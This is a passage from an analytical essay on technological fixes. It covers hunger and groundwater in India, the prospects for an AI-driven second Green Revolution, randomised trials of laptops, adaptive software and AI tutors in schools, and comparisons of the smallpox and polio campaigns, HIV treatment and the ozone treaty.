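Sen also observed that no working democracy with a free press had suffered a major famine, because its government would have to answer for it. On this view, elections and relief work protected independent India from famine before the new seeds arrived. They did much less about everyday hunger, which seldom makes headlines. India's government held almost 100 million tonnes of grain in July 2020, but the United Nations (UN) estimates that about 170 million Indians were undernourished in 2022–24. Families who cannot afford grain benefit from these stocks only through a scheme like the one set up by a 2013 law, which entitles roughly two-thirds of the population to subsidised grain that is now free.

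In July 2025 the UN estimated that 673 million people, or 8.2 per cent of the world's population, had gone hungry in 2024. The share had fallen from 8.7 per cent in 2022, but in Africa it was still rising and had passed 20 per cent. About 2.6 billion people could not afford a healthy diet, although the world's farms supply more than enough calories for everyone. Better seeds would not have prevented the famines that UN-backed monitors confirmed in 2025 in parts of Gaza and Sudan, where war had destroyed livelihoods and armed forces were obstructing aid.

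In most places, though, food production and access to food are connected. A larger harvest lowers food prices for buyers and raises the income of many growers. This may be why the new varieties helped the infants of poor mothers most.

### Punjab's groundwater

The Green Revolution also created a commons problem. Tube wells and guaranteed prices made it profitable to grow rice in Punjab, a fairly dry state where farmers had grown little rice before. Farmers there now pump more than one and a half times as much groundwater each year as rain and canals replace. Geography and You's *Aftershocks of the Green Revolution in Northwest India* reports that groundwater levels have fallen furthest in the basin of the Ghaggar river, on Punjab's border with Haryana.

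As in Hardin's pasture, no farmer has a reason to cut back alone, because the water saved mostly goes to the neighbours. The government makes this worse by giving Punjab's farmers free electricity, so they pay nothing extra for another hour of pumping. When the water falls below the reach of existing wells, farmers who can afford it drill deeper, and poorer farmers have to buy water or give up the crop.

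The known remedy is for farmers to grow less rice and pay for the electricity they use, preferably with compensation for their losses. But the subsidies now support many livelihoods, and farmers defend them. In 2020 the national government passed laws to open up the grain trade. Farmers who feared losing their guaranteed prices camped outside Delhi for a year, and the government repealed the laws in 2021.

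In 2009 Punjab adopted a more modest rule, banning farmers from transplanting rice before mid-June to avoid the hottest weeks, when fields lose the most water. This left farmers less time between harvesting rice and sowing wheat, so more of them cleared their fields by burning the straw in late October and November, when still air traps the smoke over northern India.

More efficient equipment may not save water either. In Kansas, Lisa Pfeiffer and C.-Y. Cynthia Lin found that farmers who installed more efficient sprinklers pumped more groundwater afterwards, partly because they switched to crops that need more water. Drip irrigation, which delivers water directly to the roots, could also increase pumping in Punjab unless someone limits the total.

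### A second Green Revolution

Indian politicians and scientists often call for a "Second Green Revolution". STEPS Centre's *What is revolutionary about the Green Revolution* lists what they mean by this, including drip irrigation, biotechnology and digital platforms. Amodei uses the same phrase for what AI might do for crops. The table compares the parts of the first Green Revolution's package with what AI might plausibly add.

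| Part of the package | Who supplied it in India | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds | International research centres | Faster design, also for neglected crops |
| Local adaptation | Mainly public research stations | Fewer failed trials, though plants must still grow |
| Advice | State extension workers | Personal advice by phone |
| Water | Public canals; private wells with subsidised credit and power | Better timing, but no more groundwater |
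| Fertiliser | Indian and foreign factories; state subsidies | More precise doses, perhaps cheaper production |
| Credit | Banks and cooperatives under state direction | Cheaper checks on borrowers |
| A reliable price | Government purchases | Better forecasts, but someone must still bear the loss when prices fall |

AI could help farmers most by improving seeds and advice. In 2025 India's government used AI weather models to help forecast the monsoon's arrival and sent the forecasts to about 38 million farmers, far more than extension workers could visit. Africa may have the most to gain from better seeds, because the first Green Revolution neglected its crops and one variety rarely suits a large area there. If AI greatly lowers the cost of breeding, breeders could develop a variety of cassava or millet for each small region.

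Even the research behind the Green Revolution depended on institutions. Donors paid for the seeds and the centres gave them away, which is a large part of why the seeds spread so quickly. A company that designs seeds with AI will want to earn its money back and may prefer hybrids, which farmers have to buy again every season. Governments and foundations could pay for free seeds again, but they would have to choose to.

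The slow arrival of the gains is another reason for caution. The rice institute released its first famous variety, IR8, only four years after making the cross. But ten years after a crop's first release, its yields had risen by only 9 per cent on average, partly because many farmers had yet to switch and the best varieties came later. AI could speed up the breeding, but adoption alone could take up most of Amodei's five to ten years.

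Institutions can also develop after a technology arrives. Hayami and Ruttan (1984), in *The Green Revolution*, argued that the income from new farming methods became a powerful source of demand for institutional change. Farmers with a surplus to sell have more reason to press for roads and banks, so a government need not have all the supporting institutions ready before it introduces new seeds. Punjab's farmers also used their influence to keep the subsidies that are depleting their groundwater.

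## Randomised trials of technology in education

Researchers have tested technological fixes more rigorously in schools than almost anywhere else. They can choose by lottery which pupils or schools get a new technology, then compare them with the rest. In a large trial, this removes most of the doubt about other causes, which remains a problem in estimating the Green Revolution's effect on incomes. The promises made for classroom technology are also well documented and go back more than a century.

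### A century of promises

In 1913 Thomas Edison told an interviewer that books would "soon be obsolete" in schools and that film would transform the school system within ten years. In the early 1930s Benjamin Darrow, founder of the Ohio School of the Air, expected radio to bring the finest teachers to every classroom. In the 1950s the psychologist B. F. Skinner promoted teaching machines, which gave pupils one small question at a time and immediately showed whether the answer was right. He said that pupils could learn twice as much this way in the same time. In his 1966 essay, Weinberg hoped that cheap computers would improve teaching without anyone having to improve the teachers first.

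In *Teachers and Machines* (1986), Larry Cuban, a historian of education and former school superintendent, described what usually happens when schools are offered a new device. Promoters announce that it will transform teaching, and researchers show that pupils can learn from it about as well as from an ordinary lesson. Teachers then complain that the equipment breaks down or doesn't match the syllabus. According to surveys, few of them use it much, and the reformers blame them. Cuban thought the teachers' choices were mostly reasonable. They have to keep order and get a large class through a syllabus, and a textbook helps with that more than a film that arrives in the wrong week.

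The free online courses that universities launched around 2012 did not depend on schoolteachers. Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford course on AI had attracted about 160,000 people, predicted that in 50 years only ten institutions in the world would provide higher education. Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente later studied the records of 5.6 million people who had signed up for courses from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2017–18 only about 3 per cent of participants completed their course, and the rate had not improved since the courses began. Many had probably only wanted to look around, so this figure exaggerates the failure. But even among people who paid for a certificate, and so presumably meant to finish, fewer than half did.

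### Laptops in Peru

Researchers report trial results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 SD moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and a gain of 0.4 SD to about the 66th. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of education trials in low- and middle-income countries in which the median effect was 0.10 SD.

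One Laptop per Child, an MIT project announced in 2005, designed a cheap, tough laptop for children in poor countries. Peru bought about 900,000 of them, more than any other country, at roughly $200 each. The government began with poor rural schools, and a lottery determined which of them received laptops.

*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2017) studied 318 of these schools after 15 months. The programme raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18 but had no effect on test scores or enrolment. Because schools may need time to learn how to use computers, *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) followed a separate group of 531 schools for ten years. It found no significant effect on test scores or on whether pupils finished primary or secondary school or went to university.

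The study was large enough to rule out even modest benefits. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version, put the largest plausible gain in second-grade scores at 0.05 SD in maths and 0.03 SD in reading. The share of pupils moving up a grade each year fell by about one percentage point. Some control schools also received laptops later, which may have hidden a small effect, but they never averaged more than 0.4 laptops per pupil.

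The laptops came with 39 applications and about 200 e-books, but no internet connection and no course of lessons. The government planned a week of training for teachers. In a 2013 survey, Cueto and colleagues found that many teachers had missed the training, that teachers' digital skills were no better than in control schools, and that they used laptops only a little more in class. The children improved by 0.40 SD on a test of operating the laptops, but made no measurable gains in reasoning or verbal fluency.

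### Exercises at the pupil's own level

Many pupils in poor countries' schools cannot follow the lesson, and a laptop alone does nothing about this. Muralidharan and Singh (2025), in *Adapting for scale*, tested pupils in the Indian state of Rajasthan and found that the average eighth-grader did maths at fourth-grade level. Eighth-graders ranged from second- to eighth-grade level, and most of this variation was within single classes. Teachers still follow the eighth-grade textbook. A child unsure of subtraction gets little from a lesson on algebra, and India promotes pupils automatically, so many fall further behind each year.

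Mindspark, a program from the Indian company Educational Initiatives, tests each pupil to find their level, then sets exercises at that level and makes them harder as the pupil improves. *Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) reports a trial of it in Delhi with 619 pupils, about half of whom won free places at after-school centres by lottery. Chicago Policy Review's *Digital Tutoring Could Deliver a Tailored Education for Every Child* describes 90-minute sessions six days a week, with 45 minutes on the software and the rest in small-group teaching. After four and a half months, the lottery winners were ahead by 0.37 SD in maths and 0.23 SD in Hindi.

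The Delhi result could overstate the software's effect. Pupils who lost the lottery got no extra lessons, so the winners had more teaching time as well as Mindspark, and half of that time was with a person. All the families had also volunteered.

The Rajasthan trial dealt with both problems. Muralidharan and Singh randomly chose 40 of 80 government schools to use Mindspark during the school day with all of their roughly 6,500 pupils in grades 1 to 8. The sessions replaced between a quarter and a half of ordinary maths and Hindi lessons. After 18 months, pupils in the Mindspark schools were ahead of control pupils by 0.22 SD in maths and 0.20 SD in Hindi. The control pupils improved by 0.47 and 0.31 SD over the same period, so Mindspark raised the rate of learning by about half in maths and two-thirds in Hindi. The effect was smaller than in Delhi, but each dollar bought about twice as much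 learning because the schools already had buildings and teachers.

Pupils' marks in the official school exams did not improve. Those exams test grade-level material, and an eighth-grader who has moved from third-grade to fourth-grade maths still can't answer most of the questions. Parents and officials who judge schools by exam results could easily conclude that the software had failed.

Other trials suggest that gains like these depend heavily on the school. Sarewitz and Nelson, who contrasted vaccination with the teaching of reading, might have expected this. Muralidharan and Singh cite an earlier Indian programme that lowered scores when it replaced ordinary teaching with computer sessions. They also cite a large trial in Brazil in which Khan Academy, a free American library of lessons and exercises, had no significant effect.

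### The same software with and without a supervisor

Khan Academy also let researchers vary supervision while every school kept access to the same software. In 2022 it began working with 105 government boarding schools in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. The schools had tablets, teacher training, a helpline and awards for the most active schools. In the 2023–24 school year, only 44 per cent of registered pupils used the platform at least once.

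Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, then assigned a full-time supervisor to 28 of 83 such schools by lottery. The supervisors, recruited mainly through local newspaper advertisements, did not replace the maths teachers. They got two sessions a week into the timetable, followed up internet and electricity faults, set the exercises and stopped pupils from playing games. Over 31 weeks, pupils in these schools practised for 47 minutes a week, compared with 7 minutes in the control schools, and finished 0.44 SD ahead in maths.

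That figure omits six schools where the researchers suspected cheating on the first test, including four of the five that dropped the programme because they lacked devices or internet. Including those schools gives a gain of 0.33 SD, which is a better guide to what a government could expect. More than 40 per cent of pupils in both groups missed the final test. The supervisors ran a campaign with medals and earphones as prizes, so the trial measures the effect of the whole package of support. One of the researchers works for Khan Academy. These caveats cast little doubt on the difference in practice time, because the platform recorded it automatically.

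There is similar evidence from Rajasthan, where each school using the Mindspark software at first had a lab assistant, paid about $150 a month, who looked after the computers and helped pupils log in but did not teach. In the third year, to save money, each assistant covered three or four schools. Pupils then spent much less time on Mindspark and their learning gains shrank, although the gain per hour of use stayed about the same.

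EducationWorld reports that in a trial of 14,000 pupils in 120 schools in Andhra Pradesh, led by the economist Michael Kremer, those using adaptive software learned 2.3 times as much as the others. Oreopoulos and colleagues put that gain at 0.43 standard deviations and note that field staff supported the schools. Other Indian states are now expanding such programmes.

### AI tutors

In 1984 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils with a personal tutor outperformed those in ordinary classes by two standard deviations. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that later trials found much smaller effects, averaging about 0.3 standard deviations. That is still one of the largest effects in education, but intensive tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per pupil each year. Older software can only show hints written in advance, whereas a chatbot can discuss a pupil's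 particular mistake for almost nothing.

| Place | Who took part | Length | Supervision | Final measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 194 undergraduates | Two physics lessons | None; students worked at home | Test straight after each lesson | +0.73 to 1.3 SD |
| Turkey | Nearly 1,000 pupils | Four 90-minute sessions | Ordinary maths classes | Maths test without AI | −17% with a plain chatbot; none with a tutoring version |
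| Ghana | 637 pupils | Eight months | School study periods | 35-question maths test | +0.36 SD |
| Nigeria | 1,328 pupils, 759 at the final test | Six weeks | Teachers | English, digital skills and knowledge of AI | +0.31 SD; English alone +0.24 |
| Britain | 165 pupils | Chats during maths practice | Human tutors checked every message | Later maths questions | At least as good as human tutors |
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils | Eight weeks of lessons | Teachers, with a monitor in each school | Independent maths test | +0.26 SD |
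| Tennessee | About 2,500 pupils | Two school years | Teachers or specialists with small groups | National maths test | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |

The Harvard result is the most impressive and the hardest to generalise. Each student took one lesson from an AI tutor designed for the course and another in a well-taught class, in random order. Oreopoulos and Low report that students learned about twice as much with the AI. Live in the Future, which gives the sample and effect sizes, reports that they took 49 minutes instead of 60. But Harvard students are unusually motivated, and a test immediately after a lesson doesn't measure what they remembered a month later.

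PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes the Turkish experiment, which compared three ways of practising in sessions covering about 15 per cent of a semester's maths. One group used a program much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used a version that gave hints instead of answers and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included input from teachers. A third used only textbooks and notes. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that the first group solved 48 per cent more practice problems than the third, but scored 17 per cent worse on a test without the program, probably because they had let the chatbot do much of their thinking. The group with hints solved 127 per cent more practice problems than the third, but did no better on the test. Practice results alone would have made both programs look very successful.

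The Nigerian trial produced the most widely quoted figures. Pupils in nine schools in Benin City came to computer labs after school for twelve 90-minute sessions and worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot then based on GPT-4. Teachers gave them opening prompts and kept them on task. As in Delhi, the control group had no extra lessons, so the trial did not measure how much the same teachers would have achieved in those 18 hours without a chatbot. Only 64 per cent of the pupils offered the programme and 50 per cent of the control group took the final test. The effect is still positive after a standard correction for the missing pupils. Leaving out the largest school cuts the overall gain from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. Pupils also gained 0.21 SD in their ordinary end-of-year English exam, which suggests that they learned more than how to pass the programme's own test.

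De Simone and colleagues equate the overall gain with one and a half to two years of schooling. *Five recent AI tutoring studies* explains that this conversion seems to assume that a year of school in a poor country raises literacy by only 0.15 to 0.21 SD. Dividing the gain of 0.31 SD by those numbers gives one and a half to two years. The large figure therefore reflects how little pupils usually learn in a year as much as it reflects the chatbot's effect. The same source reports that in the Ghanaian trial, pupils with an AI maths tutor on WhatsApp improved by 5.1 marks out of 35, compared with 2.1 for the others.

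The trial in Sierra Leone was a fairer comparison because AI sessions replaced half of the ordinary maths lessons instead of adding time. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) estimates a gain of 0.26 SD, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49 SD, from a version of Google's chatbot that guides pupils towards an answer. Teachers in both groups had the same day of training, and an independent firm set and marked the tests. Google was testing its own product, but its team wrote that the programme "is not a technological fix", because teachers planned the lessons, wrote the prompts and led the discussion afterwards.

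Humans were even more involved in the British trial. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM team and Eedi (2025) had expert tutors read every message from the AI before a pupil saw it. The tutors approved 76 per cent of the messages with tiny changes or none. This is good evidence that the AI could write useful messages, but not that it could tutor without a human checking them. A larger trial, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, is intended to follow 1,200 pupils for a term.

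The best evidence on ordinary use over a long period comes from 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose which grades would use Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily remedial maths sessions. Khanmigo was free to pupils, one click away and set up to coach them without giving answers. The gain was 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, about what other studies suggest Khan Academy would achieve without AI.

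This may be because pupils made little use of Khanmigo. Almost all of them tried it, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and consulted it in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, and only about one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically on each page, but pupils used it no more than before.

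The trial had no group that used Khan Academy without the tutor, so the comparison with Khan Academy alone comes from other studies. Many control pupils were using other maths software, so the gain is on top of whatever that software achieved. At about $15 per pupil a year, even a small gain may be good value, though it is far from what a personal tutor for every child would mean.

### Toyama's amplification thesis

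Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who helped found Microsoft's research laboratory in India, spent several years there testing technologies in schools, clinics and villages. Projects that did well with a committed partner often failed elsewhere. In *Geek Heresy* (2015), Toyama concluded that technology mainly amplifies the intent and capacity that people already have. Well-run schools therefore get more out of computers than badly run ones, which leave them in locked rooms.

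Toyama's thesis goes further than the observation that technology needs support. If he is right, technology cannot replace missing institutions, and giving everyone the same technology will widen existing gaps. Suppose a program adds half to whatever a school can already do. A school with a capacity of 10 gains 5, a school with a capacity of 2 gains 1, and a school with none gains nothing.

Peru and Uttar Pradesh both fit this well. Uttar Pradesh is the closest to a direct test, because the researchers varied the schools' capacity to run the sessions while keeping the software the same. But the missing capacity was fairly cheap and easy to find. The supervisors were not expert teachers, and in Rajasthan the lab assistants did not teach at all. The software set different exercises for every child, which no teacher in these schools could have done. It made up for a shortage of individual teaching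 once someone was responsible for making sure that pupils used it. Weinberg was therefore partly right, since the computers raised scores without better teachers, but they did require extra staff.

The evidence on which pupils gain most is mixed. In Sierra Leone, stronger pupils benefited more, and the estimates in *Teaching with Gemini* imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations (SD) for a pupil who started one SD above average and 0.06 SD for one who started one SD below. Nigerian pupils with better marks or richer families also gained more. But with Mindspark, weak and strong pupils gained about the same amount in both Delhi and Rajasthan. Weak pupils in the control schools were making the least progress, so this gain was proportionally largest for weak pupils. An open-ended chatbot requires pupils to read well and think of good questions, whereas Mindspark chooses suitable exercises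 for them. Whether a technology widens the gap between weak and strong pupils may therefore depend on its design.

The comparison between countries is clearer evidence against Toyama. Counting the schools that gave up, the Uttar Pradesh programme added about 32 minutes of Khan Academy a week and raised scores by 0.33 SD. Pupils in Tennessee practised for about 30 extra minutes a week, also with an AI tutor, and gained less than a quarter as much. The ratio is rough because the tests and pupils differ. But if technology mostly amplified what schools could already do, Tennessee's richer, better-staffed school system should have gained more. Its pupils already had small-group teaching and often other software, which left less for Khan Academy to add.

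An experiment in Nicaragua in the 1970s supports the same conclusion. Researchers gave randomly chosen first-grade classes daily maths lessons by radio, with questions for the children to answer aloud. Scores rose by more than one standard deviation, although many of the teachers had little training. The lessons were carefully scripted and came on at a fixed time, so schools had to provide little beyond a working radio and a teacher willing to switch it on.

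Toyama's thesis is also hard to refute, because people can usually find an intent that explains a result once they know it. In Turkey, pupils wanted to finish the exercises, and the chatbot helped them do that instead of learn. In Tennessee, pupils did not want to ask for help, so the tutor had nothing to amplify. Both accounts are plausible, but a fair test would have to measure what pupils wanted before they received the technology.

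Supervision does not always help either. Oreopoulos and Low describe a study in American primary schools where human tutors encouraged pupils to use an AI reading program. Pupils used it more, but from such a low starting point that their reading did not improve.

### What trials cannot show

Most of the AI trials lasted weeks, so claims about years of use are extrapolations. De Simone and colleagues estimate that a full school year of their programme would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 SD, assuming that each extra session adds as much as the last. Gains may instead slow, as Mindspark's did in Rajasthan. Its effect in maths was 0.15 SD after four to five months, which at a constant rate would have become about 0.6 SD after 18 months, but the actual figure was 0.22 SD. A short trial can also miss harm that builds up slowly, such as a growing reliance on help, or benefits that appear only when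 a pupil leaves school and looks for work.

A trial changes only a few schools, so it doesn't show how the school system would respond if every pupil had an effective AI tutor. A government might hire fewer teachers or spend the money saved on smaller classes, and those choices could matter more than the tutor itself. Examiners might set harder papers. Selective universities would still have the same number of places, so pupils would lose part of the advantage that a tutor gives when few others have one. Control groups are also becoming harder to find, since any pupil with a phone can use a chatbot at home. Future trials may have to compare guided use of AI with whatever pupils already do on their own.

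**Much stronger models.** The pupils in Nigeria used GPT-4, and AI systems have become far more capable since. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that students learned no more with ChatGPT-4 than with the weaker ChatGPT-3.5. It suggests that teaching tasks rarely needed the extra ability. But it compared two early models used by university students, so it is a poor guide to what a much stronger system would do.

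Some pupils in Tennessee never asked for an explanation of fractions, so a better one would not have helped them. They might have benefited more from a tutor that noticed when they were confused, remembered last week's mistakes, spoke aloud and made them want to continue. Software could also do much of a supervisor's work, including choosing exercises, checking progress and telling a head teacher that a class has missed its session. The head teacher would still have to timetable the sessions, and someone would have to pay for the tablets and the internet connection. No trial has yet tested an AI that does both the tutor's job and the supervisor's.

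## Comparisons of fixes that worked with fixes that stalled

Researchers can test school software by assigning it to schools by lottery, but they can't do this with treaties or eradication campaigns. For global fixes they have to compare cases, and their choice of cases can determine the conclusion. A critic who lists cigarette filters, nuclear desalination and Peru's laptops will conclude that technological fixes fail, while an enthusiast who lists vaccines and seat belts will conclude that they work.

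A list of failures can't show why they happened. In 1990, the political scientist Barbara Geddes demonstrated the same problem with a list of successes. Scholars had noticed that several fast-growing economies, including South Korea and Taiwan, repressed their trade unions, and some inferred that repression helped growth. Geddes looked at a much larger set of developing countries and found almost no relationship, because many slow-growing countries had repressed their unions too.

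A better method is to match the cases. If two countries use the same technology and get different results, the cause is probably something else, such as their institutions. If one country succeeds with one technology and fails with another, its institutions alone can't explain the difference. Perfectly matched cases are rare, so it helps to compare the same case in several ways.

### Smallpox and polio

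The World Health Organization (WHO) led campaigns to eradicate both smallpox and polio with vaccines. Smallpox was killing about two million people a year when the WHO stepped up its campaign in 1967, and the last natural case occurred less than 11 years later. Polio was paralysing about 350,000 people a year when that campaign began in 1988, with the aim of finishing by 2000. Cases have fallen by more than 99 per cent, but the virus is still spreading 38 years after the campaign began.

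| | Smallpox | Polio |
|---|---|---|
| Infections that anyone can see | Nearly all, from a distinctive rash | About 1 in 200, from paralysis |
| Doses needed | One | Several, and many more in some poor areas |
| Storage | Freeze-dried vaccine lasts about a month in tropical heat | Oral vaccine must stay cold until shortly before use |
| Evidence of vaccination | A permanent scar | Ink on a finger, which wears off |
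| Spread of the vaccine virus | Rare | Can spread and occasionally regains the power to paralyse |

The visible rash of smallpox made it possible to stop outbreaks with less vaccine. In late 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, did not have enough vaccine for everyone. He and his colleagues asked missionaries with radios to report cases, then vaccinated the people around each patient. This method, called ring vaccination, stopped the outbreak although fewer than half of the region's people had received the vaccine. It worked because smallpox patients usually became infectious at about the time they fell visibly ill, and because the vaccine often protected people even a few days after exposure.

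Ring vaccination is much less useful against polio. If each infection has a 1 in 200 chance of causing paralysis, a chain of 100 infections has a 61 per cent chance of paralysing nobody. By the time doctors see a case, the virus may have moved to another district. Vaccinators therefore have to reach nearly every young child repeatedly, and laboratories test sewage for the virus.

The smallpox campaign also had unusually good political support. The Soviet Union proposed it in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The United States supplied money and staff, and an American, Donald Henderson, ran the programme at the WHO. The Cold War rivals could cooperate because both stood to gain. The United States was spending about $150 million a year to keep smallpox out, more than all the foreign donors together gave over the whole campaign. Local people did not always cooperate willingly,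 and in parts of South Asia vaccinators held people down or broke into their homes.

Comparing countries that fought polio with much the same vaccines shows more clearly how much organisation matters. India was probably the hardest place in the world to eliminate the disease. In Uttar Pradesh, where crowding and other gut infections weakened the vaccine's effect, researchers estimated in 2006 that a single dose protected only about 9 per cent of children. Even so, India recorded its last case of wild polio in January 2011. It sent out more than two million vaccinators in each national round and kept track of migrant families and newborns. Better technology also helped, as India switched to vaccines aimed at the remaining strains.

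Pakistan has also cut polio cases, from an estimated 20,000 a year in the early 1990s to 31 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026* (2026). But in 2011 the US Central Intelligence Agency used a fake hepatitis vaccination drive in its search for Osama bin Laden. The next year militants in the north-west banned polio vaccination in areas they controlled, and gunmen have since killed many vaccinators and police guarding them. In Afghanistan the Taliban have restricted house-to-house vaccination.

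Herriman (2026), in *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan*, counted 52 cases of wild polio worldwide in 2025, all in Afghanistan and Pakistan. By late October 2026, Afghanistan alone had 42, twice its total for 2025. Afghan health authorities blamed the return of refugees from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Pakistan recorded its tenth case of the year in November, and its government planned to vaccinate more than 45 million children under five in one week in December, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026* (2026). At 200 infections for each case of paralysis, the two countries have had about 10,000 infections this year.

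Biology probably explains most of why smallpox was eradicated in 11 years while polio remains after 38. Smallpox cases were easy to see and each person needed only one dose of vaccine, so the campaign could tolerate a lot of disorder. Pakistan and Afghanistan both eliminated smallpox in the early 1970s despite weak health services, and the last outbreak ended in Somalia while that country was at war with Ethiopia. But organisation and security, not biology, explain most of why polio persists in Pakistan and Afghanistan when India eliminated it under worse conditions for the vaccine. The two causes also interact, because vaccinating against polio requires many visits to every home, which gives opponents many chances to interfere.

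Sarewitz, one of the two researchers who proposed the rules for technological fixes, called vaccines "an exception, not an exemplar" in *The Vaccine Exception* (Issues in Science and Technology). To show how widely people agree on vaccines, he noted that armies have paused fighting for a few days so that children could receive polio vaccine. The killings in Pakistan show that agreement can fail even over a vaccine.

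The campaign against Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch from drinking water, has succeeded almost entirely through the kind of persuasion that Weinberg hoped to avoid. There is no vaccine and no drug that cures the infection. Villagers filter their water through cloth and keep infected people out of ponds, and volunteers report new cases. Annual cases have fallen from about 3.5 million in 1986 to fewer than 20 recently. Anyone who studied only new technologies would miss this success.

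### HIV medicine from 1996 to 2026

HIV treatment allows a comparison over time because the main drugs changed little between 1996 and the mid-2000s, while their price and the institutions around them changed a great deal.

In 1996 doctors reported that a combination of three drugs could suppress HIV for years. Deaths from AIDS in the United States fell by nearly half in 1997. The drugs cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient each year, and hardly anyone in Africa could get them, although by 2000 AIDS was killing more than a million Africans a year. Some Western officials wrongly argued that African patients would not take their pills on time. A 2006 review by Edward Mills and colleagues found that about 77 per cent of patients in African studies took their pills reliably, compared with 55 per cent in North American ones.

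The price fell in 2001, when the Indian company Cipla offered the three drugs for $350 a year. Cipla could copy them legally because India did not yet grant patents on medicines themselves, only on ways of making them. That year, 39 drug companies dropped a lawsuit against a South African law that made cheaper medicines easier to obtain, and members of the World Trade Organization declared that patent rules should not stop countries from protecting public health.

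Even after the price of HIV drugs fell by more than 95 per cent, only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were on treatment at the end of 2003, out of more than four million who needed it. Many of the region's governments spent less than $20 per person a year on all health care. Treatment expanded once donors paid for it through the Global Fund, which began work in 2002, and PEPFAR, a US programme that President George W. Bush announced in 2003 with a budget of $15 billion over five years. By the end of 2008, nearly three million people in the region were on treatment.

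As with the Green Revolution's seeds and fertiliser, nobody can divide the credit neatly between lower drug prices and donor money. PEPFAR's budget of $3 billion a year, if spent entirely on drugs, would have treated 300,000 people at $10,000 per patient, or more than eight million at $350. But without donors, most patients could not have paid even $350.

Governments mattered as well as donors. Botswana began free public treatment in 2002. South Africa was richer, but President Thabo Mbeki doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and his government delayed public treatment until 2004 and turned down some free drugs. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard compared South Africa with Botswana and Namibia, and estimated in 2008 that these delays had caused more than 330,000 deaths.

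UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026) reports that 32.1 million people are on HIV treatment, 29 million of them in developing countries. HIV drugs control the virus but don't cure the infection. Patients who stop taking them eventually fall ill and can infect others again, so the benefit lasts only as long as someone keeps supplying the drugs.

The newest drug, lenacapavir, made by the American company Gilead, requires less of its users because it prevents HIV infection with one injection every six months. In a trial in South Africa and Uganda that reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women who received it caught HIV. About 3,200 other women were offered daily pills, and 55 of them caught HIV, probably because most of the group seldom took the pills. In a second trial, mainly among gay men, two of the 2,179 people who received lenacapavir caught HIV. This is good evidence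 for Weinberg's idea that a fix works better when it requires fewer decisions.

Lenacapavir also reached Africa much faster than the drugs of 1996. Gilead licensed six companies to make cheap copies for 120 countries before any regulator approved the drug for prevention. Its own version arrived in Africa in November 2025, five months after American approval. Zambia received the first copies a year later, according to the Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026). The copies should cost $40 per person a year, whereas the American list price is about $28,000. The licences leave out Brazil and several other middle-income countries, some of which hosted the second trial.

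The United States froze most foreign aid in January 2025 and later closed its aid agency, and UNAIDS reports that international aid for HIV fell by 18 per cent that year. The cuts disrupted the clinics and community groups that test people for HIV and would offer them lenacapavir, an injection that prevents it. By October 2026 the drug had reached 175,000 people in nine African countries, while about 1.3 million people worldwide catch HIV each year. At $40 per person, protecting ten million people for a year would cost $400 million, not counting staff and clinics. That is small compared with past spending on HIV, so the drug's price is no longer the main obstacle.

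### The ozone layer and the climate

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, could destroy this layer. Like carbon dioxide, CFCs do the same harm wherever they are released. Yet governments have almost eliminated them through a treaty that every country has joined.

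Governments agreed to restrict CFCs before good substitutes were on sale for every use, although a popular explanation is that chemists invented substitutes and the treaty merely followed. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but stopped around 1980, when it no longer expected strict rules. It resumed the work in 1986 as negotiations advanced. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, when no company yet sold a good replacement for the CFC in household refrigerators. In 1988 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely. Some users then found that they had never needed CFCs. Electronics firms, for example, learned to clean circuit boards with water or to skip the cleaning.

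The treaty also banned members from trading CFCs with non-members, and later from importing goods from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. The economist Barrett argues that each country would otherwise have gained by staying out, but these restrictions made each want to join if enough others did.

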